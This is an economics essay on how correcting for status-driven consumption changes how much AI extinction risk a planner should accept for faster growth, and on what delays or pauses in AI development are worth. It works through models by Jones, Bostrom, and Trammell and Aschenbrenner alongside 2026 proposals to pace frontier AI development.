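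People should therefore be more afraid of risks they face alone than of risks they share. In *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*, Ljungqvist and Uhlig calculate how much consumption it would be worth giving up to avoid each kind. If α is 0.5, individual γ is 2, and consumption fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10 percent, a person would give up about 1 percent of their consumption to avoid fluctuations that affect only them. A planner would give up only about 0.5 percent of everyone's consumption to avoid fluctuations that affect everyone.

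The same thing happens with gains. If the person's consumption doubles while the average stays the same, the remainder triples, from $20,000 to $60,000. If everyone's consumption doubles, the remainder only doubles. Further dollars therefore lose value more slowly when everyone gains, so social γ is lower than individual γ.

| Form | Social γ, given individual γ | Social γ if individual γ = 2 and α = 0.3 | Social γ if individual γ = 2 and α = 0.5 |
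|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1 + (1 − α)(γ − 1) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Difference | (1 − α)γ | 1.4 | 1 |
| Separate logarithmic term | (γ − α)/(1 − α) | 2.4 | 3 |

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner derive the first two rows, and the third follows from their definitions. With the difference form and α = 0.5, a society of people who are fairly cautious about their own consumption (γ = 2) has logarithmic utility. With a separate status term, society is more cautious than its members, because a person's curvature is a weighted average of the curvature of u and that of the status term, which is 1. When everyone's consumption changes together, the status term drops out and only u, which is more sharply curved, remains.

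Johansson-Stenman and Sterner were interested in climate change, where the choice of discount rate matters a great deal. The conventional rate for discounting future consumption is a rate of impatience plus individual γ times the growth rate. The growth term is included because people who are richer in the future will get less out of an extra dollar. They show that a planner should use social γ in place of individual γ. With 2 percent impatience, 2 percent growth and a γ of 2, the conventional rate is 6 percent. A status share of 0.5 lowers it to 5 percent under the ratio form and 4 percent under the difference form. They also find that if α rises with income, society should discount future consumption more heavily than individuals do, since a growing share of consumption goes to comparisons that cancel out.

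This result does not change the effective discount rate (r) of 2 percent in the worked examples, because that rate applies to welfare rather than consumption. The examples already include the falling value of consumption through γ, so lowering r as well would count it twice.

### The recalculated cutoffs

In Jones's single gamble, AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year forever. Let γₛ be social γ. A year of life is still worth six years of consumption today. Average utility when everyone's consumption grows at rate g is then

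W(g) = 6 + (1 − α) × g/[r + (γₛ − 1)g],

where α is today's status share. The risk cutoff is still 1 − W(2%)/W(10%). For infinite consumption, the fraction becomes 1/(γₛ − 1). The columns where α is zero repeat the standard model, and the others combine its formula with the three ways of writing status. "Any" means any risk short of certain extinction.

| Case | 10% growth, α = 0 | 10% growth, α = 0.3 | 10% growth, α = 0.5 | Infinite, α = 0 | Infinite, α = 0.3 | Infinite, α = 0.5 |
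|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 36% | 29% | 24% | any | any | any |
| Social γ = 2 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Individual γ = 2, ratio form | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Individual γ = 2, difference form | 4.9% | 9.3% | 24% | 7.1% | 16% | any |
| Individual γ = 2, separate status term | 4.9% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

If social γ is known and stays fixed, status lowers the cutoff for 10 percent growth, as expected, but by somewhat less than α. With social γ at 2, a status share of 0.3 lowers the cutoff by 27 percent. The reduction is less than 30 percent because when growth adds less to welfare, the future is worth slightly less, and so slightly less is lost if everyone dies.

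If individual γ is known instead, the risk the planner would accept depends on the formula. At a status share of 0.5, it is 1 percent with a separate status term, 5.7 percent with the ratio form and 24 percent with the difference form. All three cases assume that status matters the same amount today and that individuals respond the same way to changes in their own consumption.

The difference form gives even stranger results when α is higher. At an α of 0.6, social γ falls to 0.8. Utility then has no ceiling, and 10 percent growth raises it so quickly that total welfare is infinite even with 2 percent discounting. The planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for goods whose value is mostly status. This is a good reason to distrust the formula at high status shares, especially over an unlimited future.

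### Why caring about status can favor a leap

The ratio form helps explain the reversal because correcting for status in this form gives exactly the same result as leaving status out and multiplying every growth rate by 1 − α. If the status share α is 0.3, AI's 10 percent growth counts as 7 percent, and the 2 percent growth that would happen without AI counts as 1.4 percent.

Slower growth with AI makes the gamble less attractive, but slower growth without AI makes it more attractive, because the alternative is worse. At an individual γ of 2, the second effect is larger. Utility has a ceiling of 7, and growth of 7 percent gets close to it almost as soon as growth of 10 percent does, so average utility with AI falls only from 6.83 to 6.78. Average utility without AI falls more, from 6.50 to 6.41. The advantage of AI therefore grows from 0.33 to 0.37, and the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 5.4 percent.

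The reversal is simpler for infinite consumption. Under the ratio form, status slows the approach to the ceiling without lowering it. An instant jump to the ceiling is therefore worth as much as it would be without status, and ordinary growth is a worse substitute for it.

If there were no growth without AI, status would lower the ratio form's cutoff for 10 percent growth from 12.2 to 11.5 percent. The reversal in this form therefore comes entirely from the lower value of ordinary growth. The reversal also requires an individual γ above about 1.5. Below that, utility levels off so slowly that the loss of AI's extra growth matters more, and status lowers the cutoff. A very high status share also lowers the cutoff. At an individual γ of 2, the cutoff peaks at 5.7 percent when α is about 0.6 and drops below its original 4.9 percent when α passes 0.83.

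The difference form can reverse the correction even without ordinary growth, because it also raises the upper limit on utility, from 7 to 7.75 when α = 0.3. Each early step of growth is worth 30 percent less than in the standard model, but later steps lose value more slowly, so the total gain from growth eventually exceeds the standard model's. With a separate status term, the limit falls to 6.49, so early and late steps are both worth less.

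The size of the correction also depends on how much AI raises growth. If AI raised growth only to 4 percent, a planner who ignored status would get almost the right cutoff under the ratio form, 2.5 percent instead of 2.6 percent at a status share of either 0.3 or 0.5.

In Jones's simpler model, by contrast, a status share of 0.3 lowered the acceptable total risk from 4.4 to 1.9 percent, with the same ratio form and a γ of 2. The results differ because the planner in that model can stop at any time and so weighs only one more year of growth, which status makes less valuable. The reversal therefore requires both rapid growth and a danger that the planner must accept or reject as a whole, with no chance to stop partway.

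### Which γ to hold fixed

In *Relative consumption, relative wealth, and long-run growth*, Hof and Prettner (2019) warn about comparisons like these. In several popular utility formulas, giving status more weight also changes people's willingness to shift consumption over time, unless utility is logarithmic. An economist who raises the weight on status may therefore credit status with an effect that comes from the curvature of utility.

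Holding social γ fixed isolates the effect of status in their sense, and status then always lowers the cutoff for 10 percent growth. But a planner deciding how much risk to accept should hold fixed whichever γ economists have measured. If the evidence shows that individual γ is 2, keeping social γ at 2 while α rises would mean assuming an individual γ that contradicts the evidence.

Some methods clearly measure individual γ. When people compete on a game show, take part in a laboratory gamble or decide how much insurance to buy, their own income is at stake while everyone else's stays the same. Estimates for individuals vary widely. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner cite one large sample with an average γ above 3 but a median of only 0.9, so a few very cautious people can pull the average far above the typical value.

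Other estimates come from how consumption moves with interest rates and investment returns. Those based on national consumption should be closer to social γ, because they reflect people getting richer or poorer together. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's model supports this. As long as α is constant, people who expect everyone to get richer discount future consumption at the same rate as the planner, even though they ignore their own effect on others. Estimates based on individual households are harder to classify, because a household's income changes partly on its own and partly with the rest of the economy.

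Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of this second type. Journals seem to favor large, statistically clear estimates, and this bias exaggerated the average about sevenfold. After correcting for it, they found an average γ of about 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals. Economics studies often look at the whole economy, while finance studies mostly use asset prices.

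Elminejad and colleagues warn against taking the average of 1 as support for logarithmic utility. They included only studies that separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to move consumption between years, and evidence on that willingness suggests a curvature of about 3. Jones's model uses a single γ for both.

The values economists use in their models don't help much either. In 200 studies that Elminejad and colleagues checked, the most common choice was 10, and many of these studies simply cited a 1985 paper that described 10 as a reasonable upper bound.

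If a γ of 2 is meant to summarize evidence from the whole economy, the row that holds social γ at 2 applies, and status lowers the cutoff from 4.9 percent to between 2.6 and 3.5 percent. This seems the better reading of the standard model, because the model takes its range of γ from macroeconomics. If a reader instead chooses γ by thinking about gambles with their own income, one of the rows for individual γ applies, and the cutoff may go up.

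Elminejad and colleagues found a range for γ of 1 to 7. As γ rises from 1 to 7, the cutoff for 10 percent growth with no adjustment for status falls from 36 percent to 0.3 percent.

### Which formula fits people's behavior

Evidence about the formulas is thin and mixed. The Swedish students' choices for an imaginary grandchild fit the ratio form better than the difference form, but each student compared societies with fairly similar incomes. A formula that works well over that range may fail when incomes rise tenfold.

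In the digital decal experiment, Freer and colleagues compared seven models of status, none of which used ratios. In the best one, participants compared their spending with each peer's. Falling behind hurt more than getting ahead pleased, and a small change in a gap mattered less when the gap was already wide. The experiment gave little support to the idea that people care only about rank. If they did, they would spend just enough to pass the next person, and few participants did this.

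The experiment also gives some support to a separate status term. Participants' spending on decals was largely unrelated to their earnings, which is what Freer and colleagues expected if the value of status is added to the value of money. If status multiplied the value of money, higher earners should have spent more. However, participants took home at most £31.50, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a whole society becomes many times richer.

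A separate logarithmic term also predicts that richer people care more about status relative to goods. But in the choice experiments in *Is Concern for Relative Consumption a Function of Relative Consumption?*, people above the average were generally less concerned about relative consumption than those below it. This weakens the case for the term, but not decisively, because people who are ahead of others today may react differently from people whose whole society has grown richer.

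A different kind of survey question could help distinguish the ratio form from the difference form. Suppose your own income is fixed, and you choose between other people's incomes staying at today's average and a gamble in which they rise or fall by the same amount with equal probability. At an individual γ of 2, the difference form predicts that you would prefer the certain average, because falling further behind hurts more than catching up helps. The ratio form predicts that you would prefer the gamble. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner knew of no quantitative estimates of this preference.

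## What a year of delay costs after the correction

In Jones's single gamble, the probability of extinction is fixed, and the planner can only accept or refuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks it is wrong to see AI this way, as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice." He argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies build the technology. If he is right, a planner who wants AI still has to decide how soon to build it, and that depends on how much safer the extra time would make it.

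### How much safer a year must make AI

Suppose AI would raise growth from g₀, 2 percent a year, to g_AI, 10 percent. With logarithmic utility and everyone's consumption rising together, a year at c times today's consumption is worth 6 + (1 − α) × ln c. If AI starts today and nobody dies, average yearly utility over the whole future is

W = 6 + (1 − α) × g_AI/r.

At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, this is 11 when α is zero.

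If AI starts a year late, people are about 8 percent poorer on every later date, and each later year is worth (1 − α) × 0.08 less. The delay pays if it raises the probability of survival by more than the fraction

(1 − α) × (g_AI − g₀) / [6 + (1 − α) × g_AI/r].

Without status, the required proportional gain in the chance of surviving AI is 0.08/11, or 0.73 percent, so a 90 percent chance would have to rise to about 90.7 percent. A status share of 0.3 lowers the required gain by about a fifth, and a share of 0.5 lowers it by about a third. As in the single gamble, these reductions are smaller than the status share α because status also makes the future worth less.

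When utility is more curved, being a year behind matters less, because a few decades of 10 percent growth bring people close to the ceiling on utility. The numerator is therefore multiplied by r/[r + (γₛ − 1) × g_AI], where γₛ is social γ. The denominator is the average utility W(g) from the single gamble. The table gives the required gain in survival for a one-year delay.

| Case | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
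|---|---|---|---|
| Social γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 0.73% | 0.59% | 0.47% |
| Social γ = 2 | 0.20% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| Individual γ = 2, ratio form | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Individual γ = 2, difference form | 0.20% | 0.26% | 0.47% |
| Individual γ = 2, separate status term | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.06% |

Status reduces the loss from a year's delay in every row except the one for the difference form, where people go on caring about extra income for longer and so lose more by getting it late. Under the ratio form, status slightly reduces the loss from delay, even though it raised the risk that a planner would accept in the single gamble. The choice of γ again matters more than the correction for status. Moving from logarithmic utility to a γ of 2 cuts the required gain by almost three-quarters.

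The formula leaves out one benefit of waiting. If the danger comes with AI, a delay gives everyone another year of life before they face it, even if AI is no safer at the end. That year is worth more when the danger is greater. The next table includes this benefit, assuming logarithmic utility, and shows how much of the original risk a year's delay would have to remove to be worthwhile.

| Extinction risk if AI starts today | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
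|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| 5% | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

If the risk is 10 percent, a planner who ignores status should wait a year to bring it down to 9.4 percent. With a status share of 0.5, the planner should wait even if the risk falls only to 9.7 percent. Few people could estimate the effect of a year's safety research that precisely, so the correction will rarely change the decision at this level of risk. It matters more when the risk is around 1 percent. A year of research that halved a 1 percent risk would justify the wait at a status share of 0.5 but not at 0.3 or zero.

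Both tables leave out the people who would die during a delay because a medicine that AI might have produced came too late.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favor of pacing AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comment from Dean Ball, one of the signers, who says that most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate." That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

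Amodei's November essay also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

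Others want much longer delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that one leading company could stop first and resume training if others did not follow.

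The table shows the loss from delays of several lengths under logarithmic utility, using the formula that leaves out the benefit of extra safe time. It assumes that AI-driven growth starts later by exactly the length shown.

| Delay to growth | Required gain in survival, α = 0 | Required gain in survival, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 60 to 90 days | 0.12–0.18% | 0.10–0.15% |
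| 1 year | 0.73% | 0.59% |
| 10 years | 7.1% | 5.6% |

Without a correction for status, Amodei's proposed wait would therefore have to save the world in 1 in 550 to 1 in 850 cases to be worthwhile. With a status share of 0.3, the range falls to about 1 in 700 to 1 in 1,000. At a social γ of 2, the wait would have to save the world in only 0.03 to 0.05 percent of cases without the correction and 0.02 to 0.03 percent with it.

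The same approach can measure the loss from slower growth. If AI-driven growth ran at 9 percent instead of 10 for eight years, people would end up about as far behind as after a one-year wait, but the loss would be slightly smaller because the gap would open gradually. The loss would be far larger if the slowdown had no end date. Reece (2026), *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. If such a limit lowered growth from 10 to 9 percent forever, it would have to raise the probability of survival by 4.8 percent with logarithmic utility, or 3.8 percent at a status share of 0.3, to make up for the loss. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, which would reduce the loss.

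#### Does a 60-day wait delay growth by 60 days?

The one-for-one assumption is probably wrong, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Lifland estimated that if companies applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because each new model arrives later and so starts helping with the next one later. But it doesn't grow much larger, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

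Economic growth probably depends more on automating ordinary work than on automating AI research. If growth starts 3.5 to 5 months late, the required gain in survival rises to between 0.21 and 0.30 percent without status and between 0.17 and 0.25 percent with a status share of 0.3. These estimates all come from one family of models, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

Consumers could also lose less from the proposed wait than its length suggests, because it applies only to research on future models. A company could in principle sell a new model to hospitals and factories during the 60 days, so consumers would lose only the growth that later models would have brought sooner.

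Postponing a training run may delay growth very little. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If growth everywhere slipped by the same two or three days, the delay would need to raise humanity's chance of survival by only about 1 in 20,000 to be worthwhile. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nobody can say whether that improved humanity's chances by that much.

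The figures here apply only if a delay slows AI worldwide. If one company waits and its rivals do not, consumers lose little, but the world may become no safer. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. If they did, a delay could lower the probability of survival, and then no correction to the value of growth would make the delay worthwhile.

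### Pauses in Jones's own model

Houlden's post *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, which explains and extends Jones's paper, applies the simpler stop-anytime model to pauses. Houlden changes the model so that the danger arrives year by year while AI runs, and the economy grows at 2 percent whenever AI is off. Growth without AI makes running AI less attractive. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner runs AI for 15 years instead of 37.

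Houlden then supposes that AI would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, and that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only when utility levels off slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, welfare rises by 3.27 percent. When those conditions aren't met, the pause does some harm because it postpones the benefits of growth.

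Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent with each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which at the slower rate of decline would bring the yearly risk down to 0.6 and 0.27 percent. They showed no worthwhile pause when utility leveled off quickly. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had caused the code to return pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the published table has none.

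Waiting is also better in a separate calculation with a γ of 2, a 2 percent discount rate and Houlden's other assumptions. If each year of delay cuts the yearly risk by 10 percent, the best pause is about 15 years. With a status share of 0.3 and social γ still at 2, it is about 18 years. Even the six-month pause is slightly better than no pause in this calculation, so Houlden's results for short pauses may need rechecking too.

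The answer depends heavily on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer at a steady rate. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people spend the time on safety research. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much from the weak models of that time. He now believes an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, because researchers can learn so much from current models. If he is right, the gain would be far larger than any required gain in the one-year table, and a planner should wait whatever the status share is.

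### What status did to a climate model

The closest precedent for this correction is Brekke and Howarth's climate model. They started from Nordhaus's DICE model, in which a planner chooses how much to invest and how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions over several centuries. In the original DICE model, people work a fixed number of hours, and the best policy cuts emissions by only 9 to 14 percent because larger cuts would give up more consumption than they save.

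Brekke and Howarth let people choose their hours and gave each person the utility function

(1 − α) × ln c + α × ln(c/c̄) + 1.8 × ln(free time),

where free time is the fraction of waking hours not spent at work. They chose the weight of 1.8 so that, without status, the results would closely match Nordhaus's. The table compares the planner's best policy in that case with the best policy at the highest status share they tried.

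| | α = 0 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waking time spent working | 34% | 11% |
| Emissions in 1995, billion tonnes of carbon equivalent | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Emissions in 2195, billion tonnes of carbon equivalent | 25 | 8.9 |
| Warming by 2195 | 4.6°C | 2.8°C |

At the higher status share, people consume up to 55 percent less in the short run and 66 percent less in 2195. In return they get much more free time, and in this model people don't compare their free time with others'. With a status share of 0.75, only a quarter of the social benefit of consumption remains, and the ratio of working time to free time falls to about a quarter of its former level.

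None of this would happen without new policies. Consumption enters the utility function as ln c − α × ln c̄, where c is a person's own consumption, c̄ is the average and α is the status share. One person cannot change the average, so each person chooses the hours and spending that maximize ln c + 1.8 × ln(free time), which does not depend on α. People therefore work, spend and pollute exactly as much at a status share of 0.75 as at zero, even though the best policy is very different.

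The same reasoning applies to AI if people's preferences take this form. Customers would be just as eager to buy faster AI, and companies to build it, whether people spent the extra income mostly on useful goods or mostly on competing for status. Strong demand for AI is therefore weak evidence that people will be much better off once everyone has it. Brekke and Howarth note, however, that existing taxes on income and consumption may already correct part of the problem.

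The climate result also differs from the AI calculation in that the planner reduced warming mainly by shrinking the economy. By 2195, emissions in the high-status case were 64 percent lower and consumption was 66 percent lower, so the economy emitted about as much for its size as before. This makes sense because climate damage in DICE is lost output. Status lowers the value of both the consumption lost to warming and the consumption lost to emission cuts, and the two effects roughly cancel.

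Extinction destroys lives as well as goods, so the effects do not cancel in the AI calculation. In an earlier model where people valued a clean environment for its own sake, Howarth similarly found that the right pollution tax was generally higher than the total individuals would pay for cleaner surroundings. Frank and Sunstein made much the same argument for safety.

Brekke and Howarth describe their figures as mainly illustrative, and their status share of 0.75 is well above the working range of 0.2 to 0.5.

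### If faster growth is safer

In the cases considered so far, delay always reduces consumption and sometimes improves safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster. If they are right, delay reduces both consumption and safety, so there is no trade-off between them for the correction to shift.

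Their argument starts with what they call state risk, the danger of living at a given level of technology. The world has nuclear weapons, for example, and faces some chance of nuclear war every year until it finds a way to make war less likely. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent. If technology moves twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the risk is about 2.5 percent. In their notation, where A is the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly risk at that level, the total is

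∫ δ(A) / (speed at which A rises) dA.

Greater speed lowers this total if the total is finite. If later technology never becomes safe enough, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain in the long run at either speed. Stopping is the worst choice for survival in this model, because a society that stays at a dangerous level of technology forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve after a similar one in environmental economics. Faster growth gets society to the safer part of the curve sooner.

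The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes the growth rate that minimizes total risk as typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and the chance of survival, so even a planner who thought that 90 percent of the value of extra consumption was status would want to speed up. Above that rate, faster growth increases consumption but lowers the chance of survival, so the correction for status matters again.

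The delay calculation can also include state risk. If the world faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and AI would remove that risk, then a year's delay also lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 percent. With logarithmic utility, the gain in survival needed to justify the delay rises from 0.73 to 0.83 percent without status, and from 0.59 to 0.69 percent with a status share of 0.3. Accounting for status does not reduce the added 0.1 percent, because that loss is in lives.

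Status weakens the argument that society has to get rich before it will pay for safety. If utility is logarithmic and the status share is 0.4, governments could already justify placing as high a value on lives, relative to consumption, as a planner who ignored status would after consumption rose 55-fold.

#### When speed adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the danger of developing a technology. Jones's single gamble is a transition risk because the danger comes from adopting AI. If each new experiment carries its own fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total. But according to a passage from the later version, quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Two years' worth of new models in one year would then be more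 dangerous than the same models spread over two. That is plausible if evaluators and security staff cannot keep up, which is Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down.

The result for state risk also holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with time, regardless of how advanced technology is. Humanity may then survive forever if technology advances slowly enough for safety measures to outpace it, but if technology advances too quickly, the total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

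Slowing AI therefore makes it safer if safety research mostly needs time for people to run tests, argue about the results and write rules. Waiting achieves little if the research mostly needs better AI to find flaws in software or explain how other models work. Amodei's account of 2023 suggests that researchers need both capable models and enough time to study them. If so, a delay would do the most good after a company has trained a powerful new model and before that model starts helping to build the next one, which is when Amodei's waiting period would apply.

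## Which gains from AI are status and which are not

The status share α that surveys measure for income is an average over everything people buy. If people spend half of each extra dollar on goods with a status share of 0.6 and half on goods with a share of 0.2, the average is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

AI would probably increase the supply of some goods faster than others. Suppose it raises total consumption by 10 percent a year, with the first kind of good growing by 5 percent and the second by 15 percent. The first kind then provides a quarter of the growth and the second three-quarters, so the share that cancels is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.3. If the two growth rates were swapped, the share would be 0.5. In Jones's main case with logarithmic utility, a planner who refuses AI when the share is 0.4 would accept a 13 percent risk of extinction if it were 0.3. The right α for AI therefore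 depends on which goods AI provides, and today's spending is only a rough guide to that.

### Longer lives

Better health is probably the largest benefit of AI that has little to do with status. Jones models an AI that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If AI brings 10 percent growth in either case, halving the death rate raises the risk cutoff from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

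The cutoffs rise so much because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, aren't limited by the ceiling on yearly utility. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the whole future worth a third more even if no year gets better. A planner could then accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything, since a 75 percent chance of the more valuable future has the same expected value as the original one. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as "in the same units" as the danger of extinction.

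The next table adds status to Jones's formula and holds social γ fixed. It assumes that extra years of life have no status share, since health is among the least positional goods.

| What AI brings | Social γ | Cutoff, α = 0 | Cutoff, α = 0.3 | Cutoff, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Half the death rate | 2 | 25.8% | 25.6% | 25.4% |
| Both | 2 | 29.0% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
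| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Half the death rate | 3 | 25.4% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Both | 3 | 26.5% | 26.1% | 25.8% |

At γ = 2, a status share of 0.5 nearly halves the cutoff for growth alone but lowers the cutoff for growth and health together by less than two percentage points. In these cases, the argument for speed rests mainly on health. Cutting the death rate by a tenth, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 111 years, justifies a 5.2 percent risk by itself, slightly more than permanent 10 percent growth justifies even before the correction for status.

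Health gains also make delay harder to justify. If AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to raise the chance of survival by 0.65 percent to be worthwhile at γ = 2, compared with 0.20 percent if AI brought only growth. A status share of 0.3 lowers the required increase only from 0.65 to 0.61 percent.

Jones's figures favor AI, because in the model the death rate falls immediately with AI and never falls without it. If other medical progress would have lowered the death rate to 0.75 percent anyway, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 18.5 percent instead of 29 percent.

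The result is also very sensitive to discounting. If the effective discount rate without AI is 0.55 percent, Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 is 3.1 percent when AI leaves death rates alone and 91 percent when it halves them. Halving the death rate brings the discount rate close to zero, which makes the future almost infinitely valuable. A calculation this sensitive is a poor reason to accept a gamble that would probably kill everyone.

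### People who would die while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse aging. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence now, instead of never, then lengthens the average remaining life if

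(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The table gives the best delays when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
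|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same, and life becomes twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years |

Higher consumption has no value in the first two rows, so correcting for status cannot change them, but it could change the third. If all of the improvement in people's lives were status, the second row would apply instead, and at a 20 percent risk the planner should wait 2.6 years rather than launch immediately.

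Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but the actual rate is about 0.75 percent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are still far from old age. Under the assumptions in the first row, waiting is better in the model only if the risk is above about 19 percent. Using the actual death rate lowers that threshold to about 6 percent.

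Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his calculations do not by themselves imply any particular policy. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programs.

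Better health is a reason to hurry only if the new medicine depends on superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that other research will slow aging by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people could expect to live long enough to benefit and superintelligence would be much safer by then.

### Relief from poverty

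Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than other people, since they have less to lose and more to gain. For the poor, part of that gain is consumption, and status may account for only a small share of it because more of it goes to needs such as food and rent.

In the growth model in Hart's *Working hours, status consumption, and optimal taxation* (2021), households first buy what they need to survive. As they become more productive, they want ordinary goods and free time, and status becomes their main reason for working only after that. This pattern comes from the utility function Hart chose, and the survey results from Costa Rica and rural China do not fit it neatly.

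If the poor have a lower status share than the rich, they should accept considerably more risk for growth. Suppose the status share, α, is 0.1 for someone who consumes $2,000 a year and 0.4 for an American who consumes $40,000. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth three years of consumption to the poorer person and six to the American. In return for 10 percent growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 3 percent and the American up to 1 percent. If none of the gains were status, the limits would be 3.3 and 1.7 percent.

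This example uses logarithmic utility because, at γ = 2, Jones's formula absurdly makes a year of life worth less than that year's consumption for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year. As Jones notes, people would give up at least their consumption to stay alive, since they cannot enjoy it otherwise.

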